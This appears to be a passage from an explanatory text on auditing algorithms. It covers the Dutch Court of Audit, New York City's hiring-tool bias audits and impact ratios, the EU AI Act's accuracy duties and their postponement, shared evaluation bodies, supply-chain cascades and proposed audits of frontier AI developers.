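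The passport algorithm comes closest to a failure of competence testing. The auditors showed that the office using it had no way of knowing whether it rejected good photographs, which could leave discrimination undetected. They did not show that it actually rejected any. An algorithm like this might well work, and might work better than one with better documentation.

The framework therefore mainly tests whether an organisation is in control of its algorithm. This is less direct than measuring the error rate, but auditors can use the same framework for very different systems, from traffic fines to pensions. It would also probably have exposed the problem with MiDAS, since the state had let the system make findings for nearly two years without routinely checking whether they were right.

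The Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms deliberately, so six failures out of nine is not a failure rate for the whole government. In a wider study, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the court counted 433 AI systems and found only 5% of them in the public register of algorithms that the government had opened in December 2022. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and they didn't know whether about a third of those already in use were meeting expectations.

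### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires a much narrower audit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

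The auditor works out an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 24% of Asian applicants, the ratio for Asian applicants is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. The city sets no minimum ratio. People often compare the result with the *four-fifths rule* in federal guidelines, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

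The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply for a job, and 30% of each group would do it well. The employer wants to interview 2,000 of them and can use one of two tools. Tool A picks names at random, while Tool B has some ability to recognise good workers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Selected people who would do well |
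|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1,200 (20%) | 800 (20%) | 1.00 | 600 (30%) |
| Tool B | 1,320 (22%) | 680 (17%) | 0.77 | 1,200 (60%) |

These are average results for tool A. Its ratio would vary slightly by chance, but the lower of the two groups' ratios would stay above 0.9 about 99% of the time. So tool A gets an excellent audit result, even though it selects people no better than a lottery would.

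Tool B's low ratio is still a warning. If 60% of the people it selects in each group would do well, it selects 44% of the men who would do well but only 34% of the women who would. An employer that looked only at the last column would miss this, and one that looked only at the ratio would miss that tool A is useless.

Federal guidelines generally require an employer to show that a selection method is valid for the job if it puts a group at a disadvantage. But this duty applies only when one group's selection rate is low relative to another's, so a tool that picks at random might never trigger it. This fits the complaint by Raji and colleagues that audits of hiring software take its ability to predict for granted.

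### The case for a narrow audit

There are good reasons to check only for bias. An employer already has the selection counts, so a bias audit can be quick and cheap. Finding out whether a tool recognises good workers takes months or years, and the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The results of a bias audit are also simple ratios that anyone can check, whereas people disagree about what makes a good worker.

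Employers have their own reasons to care whether a hiring tool works, because they pay the people it selects. An applicant it unfairly rejects sees only her own result and can't detect a pattern. It therefore makes sense for legally required audits to measure unfair rejection, which employers are less likely to notice. Narrow audits can also lead companies to change their products, as *Gender Shades* did for face analysis.

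The argument about employers' self-interest is weaker than it looks, because an employer with 10,000 applicants may be glad of any tool that cuts them to 2,000, and will still find some good people among those left. Unless the employer sometimes interviews people the tool rejected, it can't tell whether the tool chose the better applicants. The case for a narrow audit is therefore a reason to start with bias, but a vendor shouldn't be able to present the result as proof that its tool works.

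### Few audits and little enforcement

Employers have rarely published even this limited check. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some presumably used no such software. The law also lets each employer decide whether its tool assists human judgement "substantially", and an employer that decides it doesn't doesn't have to publish anything. An employer with a bad impact ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law. The researchers use the term *null compliance* because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

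*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline to make test complaints, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

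Fixing the helpline would help, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, so the city would have to find out which employers use these tools without waiting for complaints.

### Accuracy as a legal duty in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who can get public benefits. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. In 2022, Raji and colleagues named the draft Act as one of the few policies that did not simply assume AI products worked.

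The article sets no minimum scores. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Leaving numbers out of the law is sensible, since no single figure could suit both a hiring tool and a medical device, but it means the standards will largely determine how strict the duty is.

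The choice of measure is especially important. If fraud is rare, as sepsis is, a detector can classify 95% of claims correctly while most of its accusations are false. A standard that required only overall accuracy would let the detector's maker advertise it as 95% accurate.

The Act also has gaps that would matter for a case like MiDAS. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, a provider can assess its own system, so no outside auditor has to check the declared accuracy. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. MiDAS worked through logic trees, so Article 15 might not have applied to it.

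None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Slow work on the standards was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. The delay gives providers time to prepare for tests that don't fully exist yet, but it also leaves people exposed to untested systems for longer.

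### Tests that auditors can reuse

Researchers have proposed ways to audit more directly whether systems work, but a thorough audit takes months and usually covers a single product. IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that invests in technology for US national security, spent several months auditing a group of language models called RoBERTa. People downloaded these models about 27 million times in one month of 2023, so many products could have benefited from the same audit.

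Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, turned part of that audit into a program that can test similar models. They propose that trusted organisations maintain collections of such tests. A developer uploads its model, and the organisation runs it on data that the developer never sees. The developer and the public get only the overall results. NIST tests face recognition in a similar way.

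Keeping the test data secret stops developers from training a model on the answers. It also addresses the problem in Ontario, where vendors ran their own AI scribes unobserved and sent the notes to the buyer. A testing body could keep several hundred recorded consultations secret and run every scribe on them itself.

The working example tests *named entity recognition*, finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Chadda and colleagues compared three models on people's names that are common in different languages. They picked this task partly because Facebook's moderation had failed to catch propaganda for the terrorist group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. After a failure like that, a team could collect posts that the software should have caught, add them to the test, and check every later model on them.

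The tests have several blind spots:

- They cover only failures that someone has already noticed and collected data on. The prototype had one test for language models.
- They may target the wrong part of a product. Chadda and colleagues could only guess that name recognition had caused Facebook's failure, because they had no access to its system.
- The reports compare models but set no pass mark, so the best of three bad models may look good.
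- A developer could submit many versions and advertise the luckiest result, unless the testing body publishes all of them.

Chadda and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark, because they don't know how a buyer will use the model. A testing body that specialised in one use, such as medical notes, could set one more easily.

### Following the whole supply chain

Most AI products combine parts from several companies. One may train the model, another host it, and a third add instructions, a database and safety filters. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that audits usually cover either the model alone or the finished product, and miss how the parts affect each other. They call the accumulation of these effects a *cascade*.

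One example is a chatbot that a company provides for its employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was briefly stressed.

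An auditor who tested only the language model would find that it replied sensibly to the information it got, and testing the whole chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not its cause. To find the cause, the auditor would need to follow the message through every part and see what each one added, removed or changed. MiDAS had a similar structure. It suspected people of fraud based on incomplete data and treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud, and the collection system then seized their tax refunds.

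Such an audit requires records from every company involved, which are much harder to get than access to one model because each company normally sees only the parts it controls. Publishing a model's internal workings, as some developers do, doesn't show what other companies have built around it. Sharing everything also has risks, since details of a product's safety instructions could help someone get past them.

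The number of combinations is another obstacle. A product with six parts, each with three possible versions, has 3⁶ = 729 configurations. An auditor can test only a few, and a later update may create one that nobody has tested. AI agents make this worse because they can choose their tools while they work, so the configuration may differ from one task to the next.

Neumann and Singh offer a research programme rather than a finished method. They haven't audited a real product this way, so it is unclear how many failures the approach would find that a good test of the finished product would miss. Its clearest advantage is in deciding who has to fix a failure once someone has found it.

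### Auditing the developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The risk from unintended behaviour includes harm caused by unreliable performance as well as by wrong goals.

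The auditors would get far more access than in the other proposals. Depending on the audit, they could examine a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company divides up its computing power, and records of its decisions. They could also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

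Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for all developers of such models. They want the leading companies to soon reach level 2, which requires more private information and a broader look at the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

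This proposal deals well with some weaknesses of earlier audits. Auditors would choose their own measures, so a developer could not report only its most favorable accuracy figure. Findings would lapse when the conditions they were based on changed, for example after a major update. Auditors would also have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. Payment is harder to fix, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

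An auditor could miss much ordinary incompetence. Unreliable performance is only part of one of the four kinds of risk, and it may get less attention than cyberattacks or stolen models. Until the higher levels are possible, a company could also hide a problem from its auditors. Even an honest, careful developer can't test its model in every product that other companies build with it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require these audits when they buy AI for health care or defence. A health service buying an AI scribe would then know more about the company behind the language model, but would still have to check whether the scribe records the right drug.
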